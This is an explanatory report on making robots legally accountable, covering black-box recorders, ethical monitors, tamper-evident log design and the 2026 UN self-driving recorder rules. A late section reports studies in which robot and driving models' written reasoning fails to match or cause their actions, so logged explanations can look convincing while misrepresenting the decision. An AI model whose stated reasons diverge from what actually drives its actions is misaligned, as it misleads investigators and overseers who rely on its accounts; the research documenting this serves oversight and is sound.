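# Designing robots that can be held to law: black-box recorders and verifiable ethical monitors

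## What it takes to hold a robot to law

A robot can be held to law when people can establish what it did and who was at fault after something goes wrong, and can check which rules its choices follow before anyone relies on it. Engineers have designed recorders for the first task and ethical monitors for the second. A recorder stores time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, decided and did. An ethical monitor, which some researchers call a governor or an ethical layer, tests the actions that the robot's software proposes against written principles, and blocks, ranks or replaces the ones that break them.

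*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an invented case that needs both. Rose, an elderly woman, lives alone with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. One afternoon a neighbour finds her on the floor. The robot has not called anyone, and a paramedic notices it moving, apparently aimlessly, between the living area and the kitchen.

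Rose recovers, and a team investigates whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping. She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet. Most of the other evidence comes from the robot's recorder. Over the previous 24 hours, the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the flat's central hub, including around the time of the fall. Its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data, almost certainly because a cleaner had wiped the robot down with disinfectant, as the retirement complex had asked her to. The robot had announced the lost connection several times, but Rose most likely did not understand the problem. The team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall but failed at one of its main safety functions.

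This fictional case illustrates how an inquiry might use a recorder, but it is not evidence that recorders work. It is useful partly because the recorder's account is incomplete. The recorder revealed a failing connection that no witness could have told the team about. But it held no trace of the fall, because the robot never sensed it, and the finding that clears the robot relies heavily on Rose's own memory.

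Someone could probably have found the fault before the robot moved in. In the team's diagram of causes, every route to an alarm runs through the hub. The bracelet and the fall sensors around the flat reported through it, and even a robot that had heard Rose shout could not have passed the message on without it. That weakness was there on the day of delivery. An engineer who had written down the rule "if Rose falls, an alarm eventually goes out" and checked it against every state of the system, including a dead hub, would have found that the rule failed.

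### Where a recorder and a monitor attach

Both designs rely on a simple model of a robot. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a draft standard for recorders, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) reduce any intelligent robot to three subsystems: sensors that collect data, a decision process that works on the data, and actuators (mostly motors) that carry out the resulting commands. They admit that real robots are more complicated.

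A recorder logs readings from the robot's sensors, choices from its decision process (ideally with the reasons for them), and, from its actuators, both the position the software commanded and the position the joint reached. An investigator wants both positions because an arm that failed to carry out a stop command has a different fault from one that never received the command. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

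A monitor has a narrower place, between deciding and acting. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe a typical robot controller as three layers. The top layer sets a goal, such as getting a beer from the fridge; the middle breaks the goal into tasks, such as driving to the fridge and opening the door; and the bottom turns tasks into movements. Bremner and colleagues add a separate ethical layer that examines proposed behaviour before the robot commits to it, in their case by simulating the results.

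Early monitors could only veto a robot's actions. Bremner and colleagues object that a robot can also let someone come to harm by doing nothing, and they want the ethical layer to propose its own actions when inaction would break a principle. Rose's robot supports their argument because it took no forbidden action that a monitor could have vetoed.

### Origins in aircraft, cars and weapons

The black-box recorder comes from aviation, where US regulators needed three attempts to require it. Grossi (2006), of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives the history in *Aviation Recorder Overview*. After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, regulators drafted a rule requiring a recorder that could survive a crash. They withdrew it in 1944 because wartime shortages had held up development. They tried again in 1947 but gave up within a year,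 again because no suitable device was available. In 1957 they tried a third time, giving airlines until 1 July 1958 to fit recorders to aeroplanes of more than 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet.

Those first recorders scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration onto a strip of metal foil. The foil moved so slowly that a whole accident could take up a tenth of an inch, and investigators read it through a microscope. Most of the early units sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where fire and impact destroyed or badly damaged the recording. For thirty years investigators asked for more data and better protection, and the Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly refused, citing cost. A 1997 rule finally required recorders to capture 88 kinds of data in transport aeroplanes built after August 2002. Even modern recorders can fail when they are needed. Those on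 Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the water in 1998. The aviation system that some roboticists hold up as a model took half a century of argument to produce.

Recorders came to cars later, with less controversy. General Motors cars with airbags have recorded airbag status and crash severity since 1974, according to Hinch, Mercer and Schultz, who worked for the company and for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. NHTSA began using these event data recorders in its special crash investigations in 1991. They cover a crash and the moments just before it, as little as 30 seconds in some cars, while a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours.

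The monitor has a military origin. Around 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, began work on software to hold armed robots to the laws of war and to a mission's rules of engagement. He named the central component a governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor checks each lethal action the robot proposes against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. It permits the action only if no prohibition forbids it (on attacking near a cultural landmark, for example) and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. If the action fails either test, the governor suppresses it and reports which constraint blocked it. The prototype ran in simulation, and the design assumes that the robot can tell a combatant from a civilian, which is a demanding assumption.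 Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when the US Department of Defense meant to use the system, if ever.

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposed that every robot should have the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal status. The paper argued that without such a record nobody could properly establish responsibility for an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. Winfield and Jirotka called the device an ethical black box. A footnote in the 2020 chapter explains the name: "Because it would be unethical not to have one."

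### Reasons worth recording

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, proposed connecting the two designs by having the ethical black box store the internal states of the robot's ethical monitor. An investigator could then step through the monitor's reasoning in the moments before an accident and see why it chose wrongly.

The stored states help only if a reader can understand them. Bremner and colleagues, who built a logging module into their own ethical layer, argue that records of sensor data and control signals are not enough, because a person has to be able to follow how the robot got from the data to the decision. That is often hard when a numerical scoring function produced the decision, and they think it is virtually impossible when a neural network did. So they wrote the monitor's reasoning part as a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by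 applying explicit rules to its stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, which may be wrong; desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The program's log can list the belief, the rule that applied to it and the action that followed.

Explicit rules also make the monitor easier to check in advance. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) builds on an earlier robot whose designers had made ethical reasoning part of its ordinary action selection and validated it by experiment. The paper moves that reasoning into a separate component, in a form that a proof tool can examine.

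The log must also be trustworthy. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that ordinary logs, which engineers build for debugging, do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. When money is at stake, the other side's lawyer can use any of these gaps to challenge the log. Du and Chen's system has each machine sign its commands cryptographically and stores them in a record that nobody can alter without detection.

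### Fault and liability

Liability is a legal obligation to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. Fault attribution comes first, and means finding out which person, firm or component caused the harm and who should answer for it. Charisi and colleagues expect liability for autonomous systems to be split among several parties. In Rose's case, these could include whoever designed the system so that every alarm depended on the hub, the retirement complex that asked for the disinfectant, the cleaner who applied it, and Rose herself, who left off her bracelet. In cases like this, the person nearest to the failure can easily get the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures they did not fully control.

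Du and Chen sort their findings under the four headings of negligence law. *Duty* asks what the party had to do, *breach* whether it failed to do it, *causation* whether the failure made a difference, and *harm* what damage resulted. Rose's robot had a duty to raise the alarm and breached it. The breach didn't cause her fall, but it contributed a lot to how long she lay on the floor. An inquiry that has to name one culprit for "the accident" loses that distinction. Naming one is also hard. On a benchmark that Du and Chen cite, built from failures of teams of language-model agents, the best methods that judge from logs picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

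The aviation model is an awkward fit for holding a robot to law. Air accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat, and they keep their inquiries separate from any attempt to assign blame or liability so that people will speak openly. Winfield and Jirotka, however, want the black box to help establish accountability. One recorder could serve both purposes, but a robot maker that expects its data to be used in court has less reason to provide it freely. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues could find no equivalent of Britain's air accident branch for social robots, and they doubted that the regulators of care homes and workplaces had the expertise, so Rose's family would probably have had to call the manufacturer.

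### Proof and testing

Verification, in the strict sense, is proof that a system keeps a rule in every case. The usual method is model checking, in which software explores every state that a model of the system can reach and checks whether the model keeps the rule. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always" and "eventually". Logicians write M ⊨ φ when the rule φ holds in every run of the model M. If the rule fails, the tool can return the sequence of states that broke it. Testing instead runs the system, real or simulated, on a sample of cases and counts the failures.

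A formal proof about a robot applies only to the model used in the proof. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used three methods to test one task, a robot handing an object to a person. Their first formal model gave a success rate of 99.999%, but only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded, as did 88 of 100 attempts by ten volunteers with the real robot. One of the requirements was a 95% success rate, which the robot met in the formal model but not in practice.

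The team had built the model as if the gripper never dropped anything. They had also let the modelled sensors take reading after reading until they got a good one, so that a sensor error hardly ever mattered. With both mistakes corrected, and a rare software failure added, the model's answer was simply the chance that nothing goes wrong with the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip or the motion planner:

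0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

A retuned simulation gave 87.8% over 500 runs. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since the team took most of the failure rates from the trials they were trying to match. But the exercise found real errors, and the larger simulation exposed a software crash that had not appeared in any of the 100 trials with people.

Bremner and colleagues accept that proofs about a monitor cannot establish that a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing. Such proofs can establish only that it acts for the right reasons, given its beliefs. Suppose Rose's robot had been proven to call for help whenever it believed she had fallen. It would have followed that rule and still left her on the floor, because it never formed the belief. Charisi and colleagues add that full proof is likely to be unrealistic for complete, complex systems, especially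 those with learned parts, though engineers can prove properties of the core.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Design documents and draft standards describe what engineers intend a recorder or monitor to do, and legal texts specify what makers must install, but none of these can show that an investigator will get an answer from the data.

Staged accidents can test whether an investigation reaches the right findings. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it using interviews and recorder data. Because the organisers write the accident, they can compare the findings with what happened. But the participants have no money or reputation to protect, so they face less pressure than people involved in a real accident. Real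 accidents are scarce and badly counted. A US government institute found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, while Winfield and colleagues knew of a security robot that bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a newspaper had covered it.

Experiments with laboratory robots can show that a monitor design runs on physical hardware, but only in the few situations that the researchers set up. A mathematical proof covers every situation that the model can represent. Researchers can also write a traffic law as a formula and run it over recorded driving to see how often drivers break it, which may also reveal that the formula does not capture the law well. Other tests put a rule checker around a learned controller, whose software nobody can read line by line, and measure how many violations remain and how much the checker reduces speed, range of action, task success or freedom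 of design.

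## What a robot's recorder stores, and what recording costs

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 lists the data fields an ethical black box should store. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called this version, 0.1, incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and he asked for corrections. His team had already tested several of its own recorders, including ones for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. The draft describes a software module that runs alongside the robot's control system or on another computer connected to it. It does not cover hardware, so it does not yet deal with the fire and impact that destroyed many early flight recordings.

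### Three types of record

A recorder that follows the draft holds one "meta data" record, one "data data" record and many "robot data" records. The meta data record identifies the robot and must include its name, its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person. The serial number and operator are optional. The robot data records form the log, and the data data record is an index to them that gives the number stored, the times of the oldest and newest, and the position where the next one will go.

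Every record contains a two-letter label, its length, the date and the time to the millisecond, and ends with a checksum. A robot data record also includes the time on the robot's own clock, in case the two clocks disagree. Storage has a fixed number of slots. After filling the last slot, the recorder goes back to slot 1 and overwrites the oldest record, so it always holds the most recent stretch of the robot's activity.

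The draft's sample record comes from a two-wheeled robot that has met an obstacle. Shortened, it looks like this:

| Stored text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `RD` | a robot data record |
| `ebbD 2022:04:20` | date on the recorder's clock |
| `ebbT 16:40:20:000` | time on the recorder's clock |
| `actV 001:-175.54` | angle the left wheel reached |
| `actV 002:102.09` | angle the right wheel reached |
| `irSe 006:0.23` | infrared sensor 6, the highest reading of eight |
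| `decC 0020:obstacle detected` | decision number 20 (turn left) and its reason |
| `wifi 1:255` | connected, good signal |
| `chkS CFA3569A` | checksum |

An investigator reading the record would also need a document explaining the decision numbers, because the draft lets each manufacturer or operator decide what those numbers mean.

The sample also breaks the draft's rules. It omits the robot's clock, which is compulsory. It gives the angles the wheels reached but not the angles the software commanded, and an investigator needs both. In a longer sample log, an order to run has the same time stamp as an earlier order to halt, although the entries around it are from about twelve seconds later. This is presumably a copying error, but in a real log an investigator could not easily tell it from a faulty clock.

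### What a recorder may leave out

The only required fields in a robot data record are the times, the record's length and the checksum. Everything else is optional, including all the sensor data, the commanded and actual positions, and the decision. A maker could therefore comply with a log that recorded nothing but time stamps. The standard covers all social robots, so it can't require camera frames from a robot with no camera. But it could require data from every sensor a robot does have, much as vehicle law makes certain fields compulsory for cars.

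A maker may omit the reason for a decision, either by leaving out the decision field or by including it and leaving the reason blank. The reason was also optional in Winfield's first code for the recorder, which he set out in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). The data structure had a decision number, and he mentioned a reason as something "we could also add".

The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. In two seconds, a person can fall over and a robot moving at one metre per second can travel two metres. The index in the draft's sample shows 400 stored records, which would cover 13 minutes and 20 seconds at one every two seconds, whereas the team in Rose's case relied on data from the previous 24 hours. The draft has no rule for locking the records after an accident, so a robot that kept moving around the flat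 would gradually erase the evidence.

The records also have no serial numbers, so a missing one shows up only as a gap in the times. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) reports that 90.3% of the rows in 51 recordings from a robot dog repeated the row before. In two recordings, new data stopped arriving for 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. The logger's old format had no packet counter either, so nobody could tell whether the robot or the logging computer had stalled, or the network had lost the data. The current version stores the counters.

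Recording also fails for mundane reasons. *RoboFACTS* (2026) reports that at one Danish robotics laboratory, only 6.3% of recordings contained a complete record of the trial before the researchers introduced software to check each one, and 86.2% did afterward.

### Making alterations visible

The checksum at the end of each record is a short number that the recorder computes from the record's contents. If a failing memory chip changes a digit, the number no longer matches the contents, so a reader can detect the damage. The draft specifies a 64-bit non-cryptographic function but does not yet name one, and the checksum field holds only eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. Neither length would stop a forger, who could change "obstacle detected" to "path clear", run the same public function over the edited text and write in the new checksum.

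The standard remedy starts by replacing the checksum with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same SHA-256 hash. That alone isn't enough, because the forger can still compute a fresh hash for the edited record. So engineers chain the records together. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, computes the hash of record number *i* as

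hᵢ = SHA-256(v, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

where uᵢ is the content of the record, v is the version of the format and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the record before. If someone edits record 57, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy inside record 58. The forger then has to redo record 58, which spoils record 59, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who holds the whole file can alter a record and quickly recompute the hashes that follow it. The chain becomes useful when someone else holds a recent hash. If an insurer receives the latest hash every hour, any altered version of the log up to that point will end in a hash that doesn't match the insurer's copy. This check still works when old records are overwritten, as in the draft, because a checker can start from the trusted hash and work backwards to the oldest surviving record.

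A digital signature adds proof of origin. The recorder signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But the signature doesn't protect against whoever controls the secret key. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar objection to cloud logs that rely on trust in their operator, which fail when the operator is a party to the dispute. After an accident with a care robot, the maker and the care home would probably both be parties, which is a reason for an outsider to hold the hashes, preferably with an independent time stamp. *Mandato* (2026) notes that certain qualified time stamps and seals carry a presumption of integrity under EU law.

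The outsider needs only the hashes and never sees the recordings, which helps with privacy law. A related structure, the Merkle tree, hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value stands for the whole log. A court can then check a single entry without reading the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

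Li tested a hash chain on logs from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. In each log, Li separately altered a record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbours and duplicated one. The software detected all 412 changes, while none were detected in an ordinary log with no integrity checks. The hashes added 1.72% to the size of the files. However, if someone removes records from the end of the log, the chain cannot reveal it unless an outsider holds the final hash or knows how many records there should be. This is a serious weakness for an accident inquiry, because the records of the accident are at the end of the log.

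Robots can use this protection, though how much it slows recording depends on the design. Li's program rechecks the whole chain before adding each record, so 50 records took 894 milliseconds, compared with 6 milliseconds for a plain log, and 500 records took 52 seconds. Li accepts that this is too slow for fast data streams and suggests checking in batches.

González-Cantón, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Impact of Strengthening the Accountability and Explainability System in Autonomous Robots*, measured a faster design on two real robots. They used SealFS, a file system that only lets programs add to a log and authenticates what they write. It provides "forward integrity", which means that if an intruder takes over the computer, investigators can still authenticate everything written before the takeover (*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, 2023).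 On one of the robots, the average time to write a piece of audio data rose from 17.6 to 71.5 microseconds, and for video from 1.5 to 15.5 milliseconds. The processor load was 0.6%, and the files did not grow. The researchers see no significant problem for real use, which seems right for audio and event logs. Video leaves less spare time, because at 30 frames a second a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds and writing it would take almost half of that.

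Protecting a log can also make it less complete. *Black Block Recorder* (Caiazza, Cortesi and colleagues) proposed storing proofs of a robot's log on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, so that auditors could investigate accidents and fraud. Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues later built such a recorder in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (2024) for Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), widely used open-source software that carries messages between a robot's programs. They ran it 108 times, with and without the protection, in a simulation of a robot in a hospital. With one hash for every 100 messages, the recorder lost less than 5% of messages compared with an unprotected one. With one for every 10, it could lose more than 30% on the fastest streams. Processor load stayed near 30% throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed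 the losses.

None of this makes the data true, either. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that ROS 2's security features protect a message once it enters the system but cannot establish that it matches the robot's physical state. Rose's robot had disinfectant on its camera, so it could have produced an authentic record of bad data.

### The one-way rule

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, but Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They concede in a footnote in the draft that these aims conflict, because the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder.

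A separate program can avoid the conflict by reading a copy of the log and answering the user without sending anything to the controller. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues gave filtered logs to Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, and asked it 16 questions, six times each, in each of three situations. On the broadest question, what had happened, the model did worst when a blocked door forced the robot to abandon a goal. Fewer than 65% of those answers were correct, rising to about 75% when the researchers made the question more specific. The model also sometimes failed to detect that a journey had ended in cancellation. A newer model would probably do better, but a tool that explains only uneventful trips well is not much use to an investigator.

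Recording can affect a robot even when the controller never reads the log. In Winfield's 2021 article, the e-puck's recorder was expected to fetch its data by sending requests over WiFi to a server on the robot, which would send some traffic the wrong way, from the recorder to the robot. The problem is larger in ROS 2, where a program can receive a stream of messages only by subscribing to it, and the sender transmits a separate copy to each subscriber. If messages of size *s* go out *f* times a second, a recorder adds at least *s* × *f* to the traffic.

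Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, measured the effect with two laptops on a wired one-gigabit link carrying about 830 megabits a second of the kind of data an autonomous vehicle produces. With no recorder, the receiving program lost no messages. When the standard ROS 2 recorder stored every stream, the receiving program lost 75.5% of them. At lighter loads, with the same settings, the recorder doubled the traffic but did no harm. Wireless links fill up sooner. When a depth camera sent data over WiFi in a mode that retransmits lost data, recording raised the loss from 1.8% to 41.8%. These figures are for programs on different machines, so a robot that keeps everything on one computer may avoid the problem.

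A second finding from Yu and colleagues matters more for fault attribution. When they made the link drop 10% of its packets at random, the receiving program and the recorder lost roughly the same number of messages, but mostly different ones. Only 9% of the messages that the program missed were also missing from the log. An investigator could therefore find a clear reading of an obstacle in the log and blame the decision software for ignoring it, even though the software never received it.

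Their own tool copies packets as they pass through the computer's network interface, without subscribing. It caused no losses in the wired test, and its log lacked exactly the messages that the receiving program missed. It cannot record data that programs on the same computer exchange through shared memory.

### How much storage a recorder needs

In the draft's sample index, 400 records take up 1,545,060 bytes, an average of about 3.9 kB each. At one record a second, a robot would produce about 334 MB a day, and a cheap memory card could hold months of records. Record sizes vary widely, though. The wheeled robot's sample record is only about 200 characters long, and writing one like it every two seconds would produce about 9 MB a day.

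Storing pictures greatly increases the space a recorder needs. The draft's examples use a camera frame of 307,200 bytes, but the draft stores pictures as hexadecimal text, which takes two characters for every byte, so each frame occupies 614,400 bytes. Recording one frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 frames and 5.3 GB a day, half of it due to the encoding. Recording one frame a second would produce 53 GB a day.

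A robot's internal traffic is far heavier still. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues list the average rate and message size of each stream that their simulated robot recorded, from which the daily totals follow:

| Stream | Messages per second | Average size | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the robot's plan | 2.74 | 313 bytes | 74 MB |
| Speed commands | 18.2 | 147 bytes | 231 MB |
| Laser scanner | 47.2 | 8.8 kB | 36 GB |
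| Camera | 25.6 | 1.04 MB | 2.3 TB |

The robot's decisions take up almost no storage, while the camera accounts for about 96% of everything recorded. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to make the decision field optional, at least for robots whose software has explicit decisions to log. Storage cost and privacy law are both reasonable grounds for limiting video.

Measurements on real hardware confirm this scale. *Boxi* (2025) describes a sensor rig for robotics research that records around 25 GB in ten minutes. While recording, one of its computers used 72% of its processor capacity and another used 49%. On small computers, the first limit is how fast they can write to storage. Yu and colleagues could not record their heaviest test stream, about 524 megabits a second, on a Raspberry Pi because its memory card was too slow. Even at half that rate, unwritten messages piled up in memory.

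Compression saves space but can put the recording at risk. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a paper on a spacecraft experiment, reports that compressing a 5 GB ROS 2 recording to 4 GB took about ten minutes in ground tests, and that the file was incomplete until compression finished. The team therefore turned compression off while recording. A robot that loses power in an accident before compression finishes could be left with an incomplete file.

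### When the controller is a neural network

A neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands has no rule that the recorder can store as the reason for a decision. The recorder can store the command and leave the reason blank, as the draft allows. The log would still show, among other things, whether the camera was working, whether someone had told the robot to stop, and whether the motors carried out the network's commands. It would not show why the network commanded a left turn.

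An investigator can get closer by experiment. If the log holds the images, the investigator can run them through the same network to see whether it produces the same command, then erase the child from the picture to see whether the command changes. These tests require every input the network used, so one frame every ten seconds is far too few. They also require the network's exact weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the draft has no dedicated field for them.

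*Retriever* (2026) notes that many learned controllers pick their action partly by chance, so the action is a function a = f(z, ε) of the controller's internal state z and a random draw ε. The log must therefore also hold the draw or the seed that generated it. If the robot queries a model hosted elsewhere, the same query may return different answers, so the log must hold the answers themselves.

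Restaging the whole event is less reliable than replaying stored inputs. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) compared pairs of robot controller runs with the same weights and random seeds, and between 28% and 58% of pairs ended differently. On one task involving butter, a controller succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts, then in 8 of 16 when rerun unchanged. An audit in a companion study found that even the first camera images differed between paired runs, but it did not isolate the cause.

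Some newer controllers write out their reasoning before they act, and a recorder could store that text in the field for reasons. Whether it belongs there depends on whether the text influences the action. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this on a robot arm run by a model called DeepThinkVLA. When the model's text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise hardly moved. Some of the cases with little movement may be consistent with the text, since a hand already holding a pot has no need to close, but the opposite movements are hard to reconcile with it. Replacing the text with gibberish left the arm's success rate at 90%, against 86% with its own text, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

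The reasoning text does affect the same model's actions in other conditions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA corrupted instructions on tasks where only the words determined the goal. Replacing the resulting reasoning with the reasoning the model writes when given the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The arm seems to use the text when nothing else indicates the goal.

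For cars, studies conflict on whether a model's written reasoning affects its driving. Karnik and colleagues found that correcting the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, cut collisions in difficult simulated scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model's text strongly affects its driving, though how strongly depends on how conspicuous the relevant things in the image are. But when *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models texts calling for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, their paths were nearly identical whenever they also had the camera images or the car's recent motion. It called the reasoning "functionally decorative" and found no measurable influence of the text on Alpamayo 1.5 in any configuration. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models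 through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested four driving models and found the link weak overall. Differences in the scenes and in how each team swapped the text may explain some of the conflict. Until it is resolved, an investigator should treat a stored explanation as a guess, and test it by replaying the situation that led to the accident with the text changed.

A robot's written reasoning can agree with its action without having caused it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, prove that if the written steps do produce the action, then the scene, the steps and the action must all be consistent. The converse fails, because a network can compute its action another way and still generate text that matches it. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's words agreed best with its driving of the three models they tested, so its log would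 look excellent in court, but the words had no causal effect on the driving.

Another approach is to examine the network's internal activity instead of the words. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) breaks that activity into a large set of simpler features, uses them to detect failures, and has a language model write a note on what went wrong. The recorder would not have to store the activity if it kept the inputs, the random draws and the weights, because an investigator could recompute the activity from those.

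## Laws and standards that require recorders

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for vehicles that drive themselves, and the rules require each vehicle to carry a recorder. Vehicle law calls this recorder a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. Lawmakers have asked much less of robots in homes and care homes. In early December 2026 the main rules stood like this:

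| Rule | Machines | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | vehicles with automated lane keeping | DSSAD | since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | vehicles with any automated driving system | DSSAD | expected late January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | the same | DSSAD | only where a country puts it into its own law |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | vehicles with automated driving | recorder | since 1 January 2026 |
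| China's GB 44721-2026 | the same | general safety requirements | July 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | nearly all products, including software | disclosure of evidence in court | products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | machines with self-evolving control systems | log of safety-related decisions | from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | high-risk AI systems | automatic event logs | postponed from 2026 and 2027 |
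| IEEE 7001 | any autonomous system | graded transparency | voluntary |

### The two UN texts

The forum voted twice on the same rules because its members belong to two different treaties. One text, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of that agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote and backed the rules unanimously. Countries that apply the regulation will accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in Japan could go on sale in Germany without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

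Neither text binds a car maker yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, started a six-month period for objections. The estimates of when the rules would take effect in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* ("roughly one month") and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (late July 2026) were therefore too early. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of the parties object, which with 62 parties means at least 13. A single country can also opt out.

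The global technical regulation depends on national lawmakers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) says that each country should start its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and that a country which decides it can't must give the forum its reasons in writing. The United States already requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, a duty that NHTSA has since streamlined to reduce the burden. That duty is separate from storing the data that would explain a crash. The agency is also rewriting its guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on data capture. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs to July 2027.

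### What a DSSAD stores

A DSSAD keeps a running list of time-stamped events and a dense record of a short period around a "triggering event" such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary by a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the time-stamped events as the automated system switching on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions the system can handle, and the system's fallback responses. The dense record contains the vehicle's movements and information from its sensors. The working group on recorders wrote this as guidance and then moved it to the annexes of the new rules.

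Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain how investigators would use each kind of record. Both work for TRL, a British transport research company that the UK government hired to help specify the data. The event list shows who was driving. If the system prompted the person on board to take over, the list should show when it did so and whether the person took over. The dense record shows what the car did next, so that a regulator can compare it with what the car should have done.

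Chen and Hynd point out that ordinary crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to fire the airbags, so they may miss collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) should save data from those collisions too.

As late as March 2026, the draft regulation had a blank where it should have stated whether camera images were compulsory. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the working group agreed in April to fill the blank with "Mandatory", for the period from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the triggering event. In May the committee responsible for automated vehicles inserted the word into the regulation's recorder annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the text the forum adopted in June includes the committee's amendments.

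A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so a recording of that length is usually enough to show when a cyclist first came into view. The draft standard for social robots suggests recording one camera frame every ten seconds, so a 14-second window would contain one or two frames.

### What the UN rules leave open

The recording of near misses is still under discussion. Chen and Hynd wanted the data to help explain near misses as well as collisions, but in March 2026 the working group decided it first had to define a near miss and clarify what recording one would add to safety. This is a loss for prevention, because a fleet will have many more near misses than crashes.

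For lorries and buses, even what should trigger a recording is in dispute. The makers' and suppliers' associations argue in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that several triggers used by existing heavy-vehicle recorders are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden deceleration, for instance, happens too often. They would instead rely on a detected collision, together with the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

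Fire is a problem too, as it was for the first flight recorders. GlobalAutoRegs reports that talks on fire-resistant storage for crash recorders remained unresolved in February 2026. In November the Netherlands proposed that a new working group study how data could survive a fire after a crash.

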